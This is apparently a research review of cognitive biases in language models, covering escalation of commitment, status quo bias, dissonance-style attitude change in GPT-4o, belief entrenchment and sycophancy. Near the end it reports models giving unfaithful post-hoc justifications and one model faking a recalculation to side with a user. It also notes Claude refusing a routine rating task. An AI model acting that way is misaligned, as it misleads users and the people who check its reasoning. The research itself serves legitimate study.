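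Reasoning models differ from other models on only some of these measures. Tsui found that their blind spot was small or negative, and in a small check by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 rejected every false step, including those among its own thoughts. But o1-preview, an early reasoning model, had the largest gap in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, and Khullar and colleagues found that a larger reasoning budget did not consistently make models rate their own work less generously. Learning to reason seems to help models notice definite errors more than it reduces their bias towards what they have already said.

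Labels can also make a model less likely to keep its own answer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, had copies of the same model answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. The prompt labelled each answer as the model's own or a peer's. Adding the labels shifted models towards the peer's answer in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. On medical questions, Qwen2.5 32B took the peer's answer in 80.0% of disagreements and kept its own in 19.2%. Without labels, the figures were 51.2% and 48.8%.

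Since the peer was a copy of the same model, its answers were no more reliable on average than the model's own, and an even split was about right. The models were mostly small open ones, and every case involved a disagreement, which is where Kumaran and colleagues also found that models give too much weight to the other side. In GPT-4o, that tendency offset nearly all of the pull of a visible answer.

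## Do models keep funding a failing project?

In the closest copy of Staw's experiment, a language model moved most of its money out of the failing division, and moved slightly more when it had made the first investment itself. Barkett and colleagues ran that experiment and three variations on o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI dated April 2025. In one variation the model usually gave most of the money to a failing division, and in another, pairs of models often did the same. Neither variation included a condition where someone else had made the earlier choice, so the results don't show that the models kept funding the division because the choice was their own. Broader tests of bias in models found one small escalation effect, in GPT-4o.

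### Staw's task with a model as the executive

The model played Staw's financial executive in 2,000 runs. In half of them it made the first $10 million investment itself, and in the other half it played a new hire whose predecessor had made that investment. The table gives the average amount, in millions of dollars, that the model put into the original division out of the next $20 million.

| | Model made the first choice | Predecessor made the first choice |
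|---|---|---|
| Division did badly | 4.65 | 5.18 |
| Division did well | 14.41 | 14.19 |

The models' funding decisions depended far more on a division's results than on who had chosen it. They gave a successful division just over 70% of the money and a failing one about a quarter. By contrast, the students in Staw's experiment who had made the original choice themselves tended to give more after bad results than after good ones.

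The model invested $530,000 less in a failing division when it had made the first choice itself, a difference of less than 3% of the budget. That is 0.54 standard deviations, normally a moderate effect, but it looks that large only because the model gave nearly the same answer every time. After good results, the amount invested did not differ reliably depending on who had made the first choice.

Even the small difference may not be due to ownership. Only the responsible executive faced the threat of dismissal, which could have produced it. The divisions may also have differed between the two groups, because Barkett and colleagues picked the predecessor's division at random, whereas the responsible model picked its own. If the model usually picked the same one, the two groups were responding to different sets of figures.

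Barkett and colleagues call the model's behaviour "rational divestment". But the Polish participants in the 2021 replication also favoured the successful division, and Staw's materials don't show which division is the better investment.

### Did the model recognise the experiment?

Staw's experiment is famous, and the prompts barely changed it. They kept the names of both divisions and the sums of $10 million and $20 million, and set the story in 1967 and 1972. The model may therefore have given the textbook answer. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that such an artificial task may have triggered reasoning that wouldn't occur in a real setting.

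To test whether recognising the experiment affects the model's choice, a researcher could put the same decision into an unfamiliar story. For example, a hospital director could give a grant to one of two clinics, see that clinic do badly, and then divide a second grant between them, with every figure in the same proportion as in Staw's materials. If recognition had been suppressing escalation, the model should give the failing clinic a larger share than it gave the failing division, at least when it had chosen where the first grant went. This would be a better check than asking the model to name the experiment, since it could recognise the task without being influenced by it.

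### An adviser who endorses almost nothing

In the second study, the model played a consultant to the company's financial vice-president, who had made the first investment alone. After five years of results, the vice-president proposed either to put the next $20 million into the same division or to put it into the other one. The table shows how often Barkett and colleagues counted the model as supporting the proposal, with 500 runs in each cell.

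| | Proposal to stay with the division | Proposal to move to the other division |
|---|---|---|
| Division did badly | 0.0% | 12.6% |
| Division did well | 5.6% | 85.8% |

The consultant never endorsed putting more money into a failing division (top left figure), but this may not reflect good judgement, because it also rejected the opposite plan 87.4% of the time. When the division had done well, the consultant nearly always supported leaving and hardly ever supported staying, even though the same model, acting as the executive, had given a successful division more than 70% of the money.

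No simple account of the model's preferences fits all four figures. A preference for splitting the money could explain why the model would reject plans to put everything in one place, but not why it supported the plan to leave a successful division. The two figures for moving may have been swapped by mistake. In that case, the model supported leaving a failing division 85.8% of the time, which makes sense, but it still supported staying with a successful division only 5.6% of the time. An error in how the researchers scored the replies is at least as likely as a strange preference in the model.

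The overall result is also misleading. Barkett and colleagues report that the model "supported escalation" in 520 of the 2,000 runs, or 26%. In 492 of those runs, it endorsed a plan to move the money away from the original division, which is the opposite of escalation.

Even with sound scoring, this design could not detect escalation of commitment by the model, because the model had made no earlier choice. It could show whether the model is sycophantic and tells a client what he wants to hear. The zero result is mildly reassuring on that question, since the model, as consultant, did not go along with a vice-president who wanted to keep funding a failure. The researchers also told the model that senior management was watching closely, but only when results had been bad, so the good and bad conditions differ in more than the results.

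### Pairs of models deciding together

The third study had two copies of the model exchange three rounds of messages before dividing the money. In 249 runs, one was a vice-president with the final say and the other an assistant who could only advise. In the other 251, they were peers who decided jointly. In every run, the model was responsible for the first investment, which had produced bad results. The hierarchical pairs escalated in 46.2% of runs and the peers in 99.2%.

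These rates are much higher than in the first study. There, when a single model had chosen a division and seen it fail, it never gave that division more than $8 million of the $20 million in any of 500 runs. If escalation means giving the failing division more than half of the money, the single model's rate was zero.

Ready agreement between copies of a model does not by itself explain the result for pairs. Each message of support stays in the context, and a model could treat its partner's agreement as if it were independent evidence, but this would amplify whatever the first message proposes. Since a single model favoured the successful division, two agreeable copies should have favoured it even more strongly. Either something else reversed the starting preference, such as the wording of the prompts for pairs, or the researchers scored the two studies differently.

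The paper's figures suggest a problem with the scoring. One table lists the average share of money that went to Consumer Products as 46.2% for pairs with a hierarchy and 99.2% for peers, exactly the same as the escalation rates. Those shares would average 72.8% over all 500 runs, but the same table gives an overall share of 48.7%, so at least one of these entries must be wrong. The paper's discussion also groups this study with the first two as evidence of rational decisions, but a few paragraphs later calls its results the most concerning of all.

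If the escalation rates are correct, the gap between 46.2% and 99.2% shows that the way two models share a decision can greatly change the outcome. It doesn't show that the models were defending their own earlier choice, because the study had no comparison pairs that inherited the investment from a predecessor. The study is a good reason to test groups of models more carefully, but 99.2% is not a usable estimate of how often such groups escalate.

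### An executive with everything at stake

The last study replaced Staw's scenario with a different one. The model played a vice-president of finance who had championed one research division for more than twenty years. That division was in decline, while a rival division was doing increasingly well. His stock options depended on the failing division, his reputation and job were at risk, and he was going through a divorce and paying for a child's college education. The researchers asked the model to weigh its decision as a leader confronting sunk costs, reputation and legacy, and to divide $50 million between the two divisions.

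On average, the model gave 68.95% of the money, about $34.5 million, to the failing division. It gave that division at least 60% in 97.45% of the 2,000 runs. Of the four studies, this one most clearly shows a single model backing a failing course. Barkett and colleagues conclude that models can escalate under enough pressure.

The 2,000 runs provide less evidence than 2,000 independent decisions would. The median allocation and the lower quartile were both 64.61%, while the upper quartile and the maximum were both 83.60%. So roughly a quarter or more of the runs must have allocated exactly 64.61%, and another quarter or more exactly 83.60%. These percentages come to about $32.3 million and $41.8 million, which are odd amounts for independent decisions to repeat so often. The model seems to have given a few answers many times, so the tiny p-value shows only that it answered this one prompt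 consistently. A differently worded prompt might give another result.

Barkett and colleagues also had no control group. They compared the average allocation with an even split, but nothing in the story makes 50% the neutral answer. An executive with no history might give the stronger division most of the money, or might decide that the weaker one needed it more.

The story also gives the executive selfish reasons to favour the failing division. If his stock options are worthless unless the division recovers, he might support it even if he had joined the company last week. That would be a conflict of interest rather than escalation caused by an earlier choice.

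If a prompt describes a desperate executive in detail and tells the model to decide as he would, the model may simply be writing a believable next scene. It would then be imitating human accounts or playing a character, and following its instructions well. Changing one part of the prompt at a time would help separate these possibilities.

| Change to the prompt | What a lower allocation would suggest |
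|---|---|
| A predecessor championed the division, and the executive's finances stay the same | The described past choice had been raising the allocation |
| The executive championed the division but has no money tied to it | Financial interest had been raising it |
| The model gives the company independent advice about the same facts | Playing the executive had been raising it |
| The prompt no longer mentions sunk costs, reputation or legacy | The instruction itself had been raising it |

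The first change comes closest to testing escalation, but the model never chose the division, and the twenty years of support are only described to it. A fuller test would have the model make the first investment in an earlier turn and would leave out the divorce.

### Broader tests of commitment

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* covers more models and avoids several of these problems. It tests 20 models from 2024 or earlier for 30 biases, with 1,000 tests per bias spread over 200 management situations. Its escalation test attributes a mistaken past decision either to the model or to another actor. The model then rates how strongly it intends to change that decision, from 0% to 100%.

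The score is the difference between the two ratings divided by the larger one. It runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model was more reluctant to change its own decision than someone else's. GPT-4o scored 0.12. A model would get about that score if its average ratings were 60% for changing its own decision and 68% for changing someone else's. Escalation comes 21st in the chart of all 30 biases, which appears to run from the highest average score across models to the lowest.

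This is weak evidence of escalation, but it comes from a cleaner comparison than any in the four studies by Barkett and colleagues. It also differs in direction from o4-mini's result on Staw's task, possibly because the varied business settings are harder to recognise than a copy of a famous experiment. But the two studies used different models and measures, and in this test the model only read that it had made the decision.

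A second test in the same collection is closer to what Schultze and colleagues found in people, who gave more weight to evidence in favour of reinvesting. The model receives a proposal of its own and a list of arguments against it, then counts how many are relevant. The prompt states either that the model has already decided on the proposal or that it has not yet decided. The researchers call this confirmation bias, but the test measures whether a stated commitment leads a model to dismiss criticism. GPT-4o scored 0.00, so being told that it had already decided made no difference on average.

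Neither test varies how much money anyone has spent, so neither measures the effect of sunk costs. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the collection as showing that models recommend continuing failing projects when a prompt mentions sunk costs, but the escalation test could not have shown that. *CogBias* also reuses the collection on three models and lists "Sunk Cost & Escalation" as one of its categories. However, its overall result for judgement biases pools all 30 types and gives no separate estimate for sunk costs or commitment.

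In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 16 classic questions from psychology, none about sunk costs or commitment. They found that larger models answered more like people when a question concerned preferences, and more rationally when it concerned beliefs. Extending either half of that finding to escalation would be risky, because someone who keeps funding a failing project may dislike taking a loss, which is a preference, or may overestimate the chance of recovery, which is a belief.

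### Favouring the policy already in place

The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (October 2026) reports that chatbots favor existing conditions over change. It describes a journal article by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović, who put 7,548 queries about cars, recipes, home heating and climate policy to at least six models each. Their main result was that, on the policy questions, the chatbots recommended going ahead with a plan about 70% of the time if it was already in place and about 34% of the time if it was new.

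In one dilemma from ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a political staffer asks a chatbot whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. The chatbot advises against the pause, but if the pause is already policy and the staffer asks about repealing it, the same chatbot advises keeping it. The researchers wrote 24 such dilemmas and tested each with losses from 1% to 100%, once as a new plan and once as an existing one. Six chatbots gave 28,800 answers in all.

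Varying the cost makes the result easier to interpret. If a chatbot approved every plan up to some maximum cost and rejected the rest, the averages would put its limit at 34% for a new plan and 70% for an existing one. It would then accept about twice the cost to keep a policy as to introduce it, whereas an adviser who judged only the trade-off would have the same limit in both cases. Real answers are unlikely to follow this rule exactly.

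The pattern was similar across chatbots. According to ScholarPeer, differences between chatbots explained only 6.2% of the variation, and two newer models from 2026 behaved the same way. But the researchers found no strong sign of the bias in advice about recipes or home heating. Chatbots were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car to a user whose old car was electric, though the researchers call that result tentative. Suggesting one may also be good advice, since someone who has owned an electric car probably has somewhere to charge it.

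This is status quo bias rather than attachment to one's own choice. The chatbots had not introduced the policies or recommended them earlier in the conversation, and they were not told that a policy was failing. The researchers also did not vary who had adopted it. A chatbot could favour an existing policy because repeal is disruptive, or because someone presumably had reasons for adopting it. It might also be agreeing with a user who seems committed to the policy, since the University of Waterloo describes the chatbots as reinforcing decisions that users had already made.

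Status quo bias in models also depends on the task. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* gives each model two options, first with one labelled as the current arrangement and then with the other. On average, the 20 models tended strongly to choose the option that was not labelled as current. They also scored strongly negative for the disposition effect, people's tendency to sell winning investments too early and hold losing ones too long. These older models therefore tended to favour change when choosing between business options, while the chatbots in the 2026 study tended to oppose it on policy questions.

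A small change would turn the wind-turbine question into a test of attachment. In one version, the chatbot would recommend the pause in an earlier turn. In the other, the user would say that a different adviser had recommended it. In both versions, the pause would already be in place, and the chatbot would read the same evidence that the pause was working badly. Status quo bias should increase support for the pause equally in both, so any extra support in the first version would come from the chatbot having made the recommendation itself.

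## Do models change their stated attitudes to fit what they have written?

OpenAI's GPT-4o rated Vladimir Putin more highly after writing an essay in his favour, and lower after writing one against him, although the researchers had asked it to ignore the essay. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, report that the shift was larger when the prompt offered the model a choice of sides than when it assigned one. They concluded that GPT-4o had developed something that works like a human self. Other researchers have reproduced the basic shift. The effect of choice is less certain, because the evidence comes mainly from one way of wording the prompts, and the largest experiment on people found no such effect.

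### Essays for and against Putin

The first study consisted of 150 separate conversations with GPT-4o. In 50 of them, the researchers asked for an essay of about 600 words on whether Putin was a good or a bad leader. They said the model could "freely choose" which side to argue, but that they already had some essays against Putin and needed more in his favour. In another 50 they said the reverse, and in the last 50 they asked for an essay about the normal distribution (the bell curve).

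The researchers then announced an unrelated task and asked GPT-4o for its "true perceptions" of Putin. It rated him from 1 to 7 on his leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic policies and his vision. They asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation so that no answer could affect another. They hoped that asking GPT-4o to ignore the essay would stop it from guessing what they thought of Putin and echoing it.

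Compared with the neutral essay, the favourable one raised a combined score by 2.2 standard deviations and the hostile one lowered it by 1.8. The equivalent figure in the 39-laboratory human replication was 0.26. However, standard deviations exaggerate the model's shift because GPT-4o's answers vary so little. Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* reports that, after a free choice, the leadership rating was 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale following a favourable essay than a hostile one. If the rating after the neutral essay falls about midway, each essay moved the rating by about 0.75 points. The students moved by 0.46 points on a nine-point scale. As a share of the scale, the model therefore moved about twice as far as the students, whereas the standard deviations suggest about eight times as far.

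The essays also probably did not contradict a view GPT-4o already expressed. In an early pilot, its average leadership rating after a neutral essay was 3.98, where 4 meant "neither good nor bad". Bem's self-perception theory therefore fits this case better than dissonance theory.

### How much the offer of a choice added

The second study had 900 conversations, 150 in each of six groups. Three groups received the same offer of a choice as before. The other three received an order, which for the favourable essay ended "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin." The table shows the average combined scores, where zero is the average of all the conversations.

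| | Ordered to write it | Offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Essay for Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Neutral essay | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Essay against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Shift from neutral, essay for Putin | +0.95 | +1.24 |
| Shift from neutral, essay against Putin | −0.81 | −1.09 |

In a direct comparison of the two columns, choice had a large effect after favourable essays (d = 0.981, nearly one standard deviation) and a small one after hostile essays (d = 0.252). The second effect was not significant when the researchers used only GPT-4o's numerical ratings and not its verbal ones (p = 0.07). But choice also raised ratings slightly after the neutral essay, which inflates the first effect and shrinks the second. Measured from the neutral-essay ratings, both shifts were about a third larger with choice, and both increases were statistically significant. About three-quarters of the shift seen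 with choice also occurred without it.

GPT-4o might have written better essays when it had a choice, and been more persuaded by them. To test this, the researchers had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin on clarity, favourability to him, the author's apparent attitude to him, and how well they would satisfy a reader who shared the author's views. They had wanted to ask about persuasiveness directly, but Claude would not call any favourable essay persuasive. The ratings differed slightly between the groups, but adjusting for these differences only reduced the estimated effect of choice from 0.56 to 0.53. Essay quality is therefore an unlikely explanation, although Claude gave nearly every essay close to full marks for clarity, so its ratings could have missed small differences.

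A bigger problem is that the two prompts differ in more than whether they offer a choice. The choice prompt explained why the researchers needed one kind of essay, and its closing request mentioned both sides. The other prompt gave no reason and stated its demand twice. Any of these differences could have affected the ratings. Running each prompt 150 times does little to show how other wordings of the same choice would affect them.

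### Mixed results in the pilot studies

Lehr and colleagues ran 12 smaller pilots beforehand, and the table covers the first nine. "Yes" means that choice reliably enlarged the shift away from the neutral essay. From the fifth pilot on, GPT-4o also had to agree, in ten words or fewer, that it had or had not chosen freely.

| Pilot | What GPT-4o rated | Conversations per essay and choice condition | Larger shift after a favourable essay? | Larger shift after a hostile essay? |
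|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Putin's leadership | 50 | No | Yes |
| 2 | Putin's vision | 50 | No | Yes |
| 3 | Putin's leadership style | 50 | Unclear | Unclear |
| 4 | Xi Jinping's leadership | 20 | No | No |
| 5 | Xi Jinping's leadership | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | Abdel Fattah El-Sisi's leadership | 15 | Yes | No |
| 7 | Putin's effect on Russia | 15 | No | No |
| 8 | Putin's leadership style | 15 | No | No |
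| 9 | Putin's economic policies | 15 | No | Yes |

Choice enlarged both shifts in only one of the nine pilots. Most of these pilots were too small to rule out a moderate effect, and ChatGPT's memory feature spoiled the third by saving notes in one neutral group but not the other. Lehr and colleagues read the later pilots more favourably, counting four of the last five as showing an effect of choice. They include the seventh because the two groups that wrote favourable essays differed when compared directly.

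Harvard reports that essays on Xi and El-Sisi confirmed the main result. The pilot evidence for this comes from groups of 15 or 20 conversations, and the first attempt with Xi found no reliable effect of choice.

The preregistered study is much stronger evidence than any pilot. But the researchers chose its wording after seeing the early results, and they added the request to ignore the essay partly because they expected it to make the effect of choice clearer. So the study shows that offering GPT-4o a choice can change its ratings, but not how often it would.

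### The argument from choice to selfhood

Lehr told Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT mimics human cognitive dissonance in psychological experiments, study finds*, that he had expected the essays to affect the ratings but not the offer of a choice, and that his team almost left choice out of the early pilots. The conclusion about selfhood depends on that surprise. In outline, the argument runs:

1. GPT-4o's ratings shifted further when the prompt offered a choice.
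2. If the ratings were only following the tone of the text in the context, an offer of choice would make no difference.
3. In people, choice matters because a freely chosen act reflects on the person who chose it. Every major theory of the effect assumes a self, at least as a point of reference.
4. GPT-4o therefore has "an analog form of humanlike cognitive selfhood".

Lehr and colleagues think GPT-4o most likely mimics a human pattern, and say nobody yet knows how closely its underlying mechanisms match those in humans. They do not claim that it is conscious or feels discomfort.

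The second premise is too narrow, because the context shows whether the essay was voluntary as well as its tone. People who volunteer to defend a politician usually mean it, while people who write under orders often don't. A model that has learned this from its training text could predict warmer ratings after a voluntary essay because a willing author would probably give them. It would be inferring the views of the character it is writing, much as people in Bem's account infer their own views by observing themselves. Lehr and colleagues could reply that by a functional self they mean only that the model treats the author's views as its own. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much the word "self" should imply.

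### The commentary and the reply

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, also dispute the second premise. They argue that everything that influences a model's answer does so through its context, so the context can't be an alternative to some other explanation. The words that offer a choice are part of the context, just as the essay is. Small and apparently irrelevant changes to a prompt can alter a model's output dramatically, and Cummins and colleagues see no evidence that offering a choice is a different kind of change.

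This objection is fair, but it doesn't explain the direction of the result. Being offered a choice raised the ratings after favourable essays and lowered them after hostile ones, as dissonance theory predicts. If an irrelevant change were equally likely to enlarge or reduce each shift, it would enlarge both about one time in four. The pattern is weak evidence that the meaning of the offer mattered, because it comes from only one pair of wordings.

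Cummins and colleagues also repeated the first study three times, varying whether GPT-4o wrote the essay or the user supplied it. The first repeat used the ordinary chat interface, the second used OpenAI's API, and the third used a single block of text marked as either the user's or the model's. The ratings followed the essay in every condition, so a model can be swayed by an essay it didn't write.

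They also make the stronger claim that the model does not meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's. Their result doesn't establish this, because an essay could sway the model in both cases but have a larger effect when the model wrote it. Evidence from other tasks also contradicts the claim. When Kumaran and colleagues attributed a visible answer to another model, the usual reluctance to change it disappeared. Cummins and colleagues did not vary choice in their reruns either, so they did not test the first premise.

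In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) reject the charge that they treated the model as a person, pointing out that they had described mimicry and denied that their results indicated sentience. They also present new data which, they say, "invalidate" the commentary's evidential claim that authorship makes no difference. Data would count against that claim if they showed that GPT-4o shifts its stated attitude more after its own essay than after the same essay from a user. Even a clear difference would not strengthen the inference from choice to selfhood, because a model can respond differently to text marked as its own without responding to whether it chose to write it.

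*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines two common arguments that language models have no mental states. One shows that their humanlike behaviour breaks down when conditions change, and the other gives a different causal explanation of the behaviour. The paper concludes that both can weaken the case for mental states but neither refutes it. Cummins and colleagues use both kinds of argument, so their commentary can't show that GPT-4o lacks a functional self. But Lehr and colleagues are the ones making the positive claim, and an effect of choice that has other plausible explanations isn't enough to support it.

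### Resembling people or resembling the textbook

The third premise, which is about people, may be wrong, since the 39-laboratory replication found no effect of choice. But GPT-4o may still resemble people if Eddie Harmon-Jones, one of Lehr's co-authors, is right that the low-choice students in the replication felt too free.

Lehr and colleagues suggested that GPT-4o's large shift under orders might not be humanlike, because they considered it untypical of people. But the students in the replication also shifted under orders. If the replication is right, the less humanlike part is GPT-4o's extra shift under choice, which the students did not show and which led Lehr and colleagues to propose a self.

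A model could have learned that pattern from descriptions of people. Lehr told Harvard that cognitive dissonance "isn't known to be embedded in language" the way group biases are. But psychology textbooks have reported for decades that people change their attitudes more when they act freely, and the prompts in this study used the standard instructions from experiments on this effect. GPT-4o's training data probably contains many more summaries of the theory than transcripts of students rating things after writing essays.

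Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, show that scientific reports can influence models in this way. They gave GPT-4o and a Qwen model the abstract of one of three research reviews on loss aversion, which reported that people weigh a loss 1.96, 1.31 or 1.07 times as heavily as an equal gain. The models then decided whether to accept each of a series of coin-toss gambles. The more loss aversion the review reported, the more the models showed, even though the reviews described it as a bias. However, the prompt had told the models to use only the information provided, so some of the effect came from following that instruction. The models also had the reviews in context, whereas GPT-4o would have had to recall the dissonance literature from its training.

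### Testing the textbook explanation

The easiest test is to vary the wording of the choice. Researchers could write 20 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair granting a choice and the other denying it, without using the phrase "freely choose". For example, an editor might let the model pick a side of a debate in one prompt and assign it a side by coin toss in the other. If GPT-4o responds to having a choice, most pairs should show the effect. If the effect depends on incidental features of a prompt, it should appear in some pairs and reverse in others. An effect that appears only with the classic laboratory phrasing would suggest that the model recognises the experiment.

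A model that had learned the textbook principle well could apply it to any wording, so a second test should vary the account of human behaviour given earlier in the conversation. Half of the conversations could begin with a short article reporting that choice increases attitude change, and the other half with one reporting that it doesn't. If the effect of choice grows after the first article and disappears after the second, the model is following accounts of human behaviour. The essay should come several turns later, as part of a task that doesn't look like an experiment, or the model may treat the article as an instruction.

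It would also help to use an unfamiliar topic, such as an invented mayor whose record is listed in the prompt. GPT-4o would then have no existing opinions about her, and the topic would not resemble the one in the published study. The essay itself might have a larger effect, since it would make up more of the model's information about the mayor, so the experiment should measure how much giving the model a choice adds to that effect.

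Testing the claim about selfhood requires an experiment that varies both who wrote the essay and whether the writer chose its side. Suppose that GPT-4o's ratings shift by 0.9 after it writes an essay for an assigned side and by 1.2 after it writes one for a side it chose. The researchers would then show it the same essays in a user's message, saying that another writer had chosen the side or been assigned it. If the shifts are again 0.9 and 1.2, the model is responding to signs of sincerity in whoever wrote the essay, and no self is needed to explain the result. If both shifts are 0.9, choice matters only when the essay is the model's own, which would be much better evidence for the view of Lehr and colleagues than anything in their original study. A model with a functional self might still find a willing writer slightly more persuasive, so the researchers should compare how much choice increases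 the shift for the model's own essays and for another writer's.

### Other models and simulated participants

Lehr told Dolan that he didn't know whether the effects would appear in other models or were specific to GPT-4o. That model dates from 2024, and newer ones may respond less strongly. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, for example, both GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 gave higher ratings of guilt when the incriminating evidence came last, but the effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2.

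Some later work on other models uses "dissonance" for different things. In *AI Through the Human Lens*, Kundu and Goswami (2025) gave Mixtral, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3 scenarios involving conflicting beliefs or behaviour. Another model scored the replies for contradictions, coherence, justification and sensitivity to context. The replies contained contradictions and a good deal of rationalisation. But the researchers did not measure an attitude before and after an essay, so a contradictory reply could reflect confusion as easily as an attempt to restore consistency.

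*Confident but Conflicted* (Lerman, 2026) challenged four models on 12 claims from health science, varying the authority of the source and the quality of the evidence. The models varied substantially in how easily they gave way, but almost no challenge changed any model's position on clearly false claims. This was a test of persuasion, since the conflict came from outside rather than from anything the models had written. Still, the results suggest that the Putin ratings were so easy to shift partly because there is no settled answer to whether someone is a "somewhat bad" or a "slightly bad" leader.

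In a follow-up study, *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemma 2 to play the participants in classic experiments, giving each one its own personality and memories. They simulated Brehm's product ratings, Festinger and Carlsmith's boring task, and a 1975 experiment in which people expected to have to eat a worm. A separate "Game Master" program ran each scene and determined the result of each action.

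Some characters followed one of three procedures that the researchers had derived from theories. The first kind of character, based on Festinger's theory, summarised its situation, then listed relevant attitudes and beliefs and looked for conflicts among them. If it found an important conflict, the program recorded that the character felt discomfort. The character then thought of three ways to resolve the conflict, such as changing an attitude, and stored the most plausible in its memory. The second kind looked only for threats to its view of itself as moral or competent. The third, based on Bem's theory, used three questions to infer its attitude from its behaviour.

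All three kinds of character with such a procedure reproduced the classic results. Characters without one, which simply continued the text, showed no attitude change in any experiment. This counts against the simplest form of the textbook explanation, because a model that automatically repeated textbook findings should have repeated the result of the boring task, one of the most famous experiments. However, the characters' life stories may have disguised the experiment, and Gemma 2 is a different model from GPT-4o. The characters also told only a brief lie, whereas GPT-4o had 600 words of its own argument in its context.

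The successes are weaker evidence about language models than they look, because the researchers wrote the attitude change into the procedure. They also had to adjust the scenes by hand until the results were stable. For example, when every character started the day in a café, the setting clashed with some of their personalities and created dissonance unrelated to the experiment. The simulations are more informative about the theories. Three procedures produced the same pattern of behaviour, though only two involved discomfort, so a model that shows the pattern could be following any of the three or doing something else.

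## Does further reasoning or a user's objection move a model off its first answer?

Further reasoning tends to move a language model slightly further towards the view it started with. He, Shirado and colleagues found this in nearly every test where a model reasoned step by step. A user's objection, however, often moves a model away from its first answer. In a November 2026 report by UNESCO and University College London, all 15 models tested gave up some correct answers about the climate when challenged. How far a model moves depends mostly on how sure it was at first, but also on how the user words the objection and on which model it is.

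### The martingale property

Suppose a forecaster is 70% sure that a bill will become law, and a committee votes on it tomorrow. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the committee will approve the bill, which would raise her confidence to 90%. There is a 40% chance that it will reject the bill, which would lower her confidence to 40%. On average, she expects tomorrow's confidence to be:

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%

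The average of her possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each is, is the same as her estimate today. If she gave the committee an 80% chance of approving, that average would be 80%, so her estimate should already be 80% today. A rational reasoner can expect to change her mind, but she can't expect her estimate to rise or fall on average. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

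He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, apply this rule to a model's written reasoning. They treat the start of the reasoning as the model's first view and later text as its updated view. If the first view predicts the direction of the change, the model shows belief entrenchment. To measure this, they take many questions and fit a straight line:

change in confidence = M × starting confidence + a constant

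The slope M is the Martingale Score, which should be zero for a rational reasoner. With a score of 0.10, two claims that start at 80% and 30% will be 55 points apart instead of 50 after one step of reasoning. The published scores are for single steps, so the effect could build up over a long chain.

### How much models entrench

He and colleagues tested GPT-4o, two DeepSeek models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama 4 models on three kinds of question. Some were forecasting questions from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket, about events that happened after the models' training. Others were about opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post a view and invite counterarguments. The rest were about whether a conference should accept a paper, based on its abstract and reviews. GPT-4o rated how confident the reasoning sounded at each step.

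When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for r/ChangeMyView. At those rates, a 50-point gap between two starting views would grow by about two, four and five points per step. Telling the models to think critically barely changed the overall average, which was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with no instruction.

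Entrenchment fell on two of the three tasks when two copies of a model debated opposite sides. For forecasts, 12 of the 18 debate scores were slightly negative, and none differed reliably from zero. For r/ChangeMyView, the average score fell from 0.103 to about 0.072. For paper reviews, every debate score was positive, and the average rose to about 0.143.

He and colleagues also compared Martingale Scores with forecast accuracy, measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower Brier scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. For step-by-step forecasts, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 to one slightly worse. The link remained after they controlled for model, prompt and reasoning method. They call the link causal, but they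 compared existing set-ups rather than changing entrenchment alone. They did not demonstrate the link for paper reviews.

A positive score could reflect a change in wording alone. A model might open with a cautious sentence and close with a firm one while leaning the same way throughout, and the judge would record rising confidence. Random errors by the judge can't explain a positive score, because they push the score down. If the judge accidentally rates the first view too high, its next rating will tend to be lower.

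### Reasons for an answer already settled

Reasoning could entrench a view by justifying an answer the model has in effect already reached. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their written reasoning defended the choice without mentioning the pattern. In 2025 Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found similar justifications without planting a hint. When asked separately whether X was bigger than Y and whether Y was bigger than X, models sometimes said "yes" to both and gave a plausible argument each time. People in the choice-blindness experiments likewise explained choices they hadn't made.

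*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which the model's justification favoured the user's view instead of its own first answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 had correctly answered a yes-or-no question after working through 54 rounds of arithmetic. When a user stated the opposite opinion, the model wrote that it was recalculating, showed no working, and gave a new, wrong number that supported the user.

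The study covers 11 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including several from 2026. In the main task, a model reads one of 240 short moral stories and judges whether the narrator acted wrongly. The researchers then replay the conversation with and without one scripted sentence from the user and ask for the verdict again. They measure the sentence's effect as the difference in how often the verdict changes.

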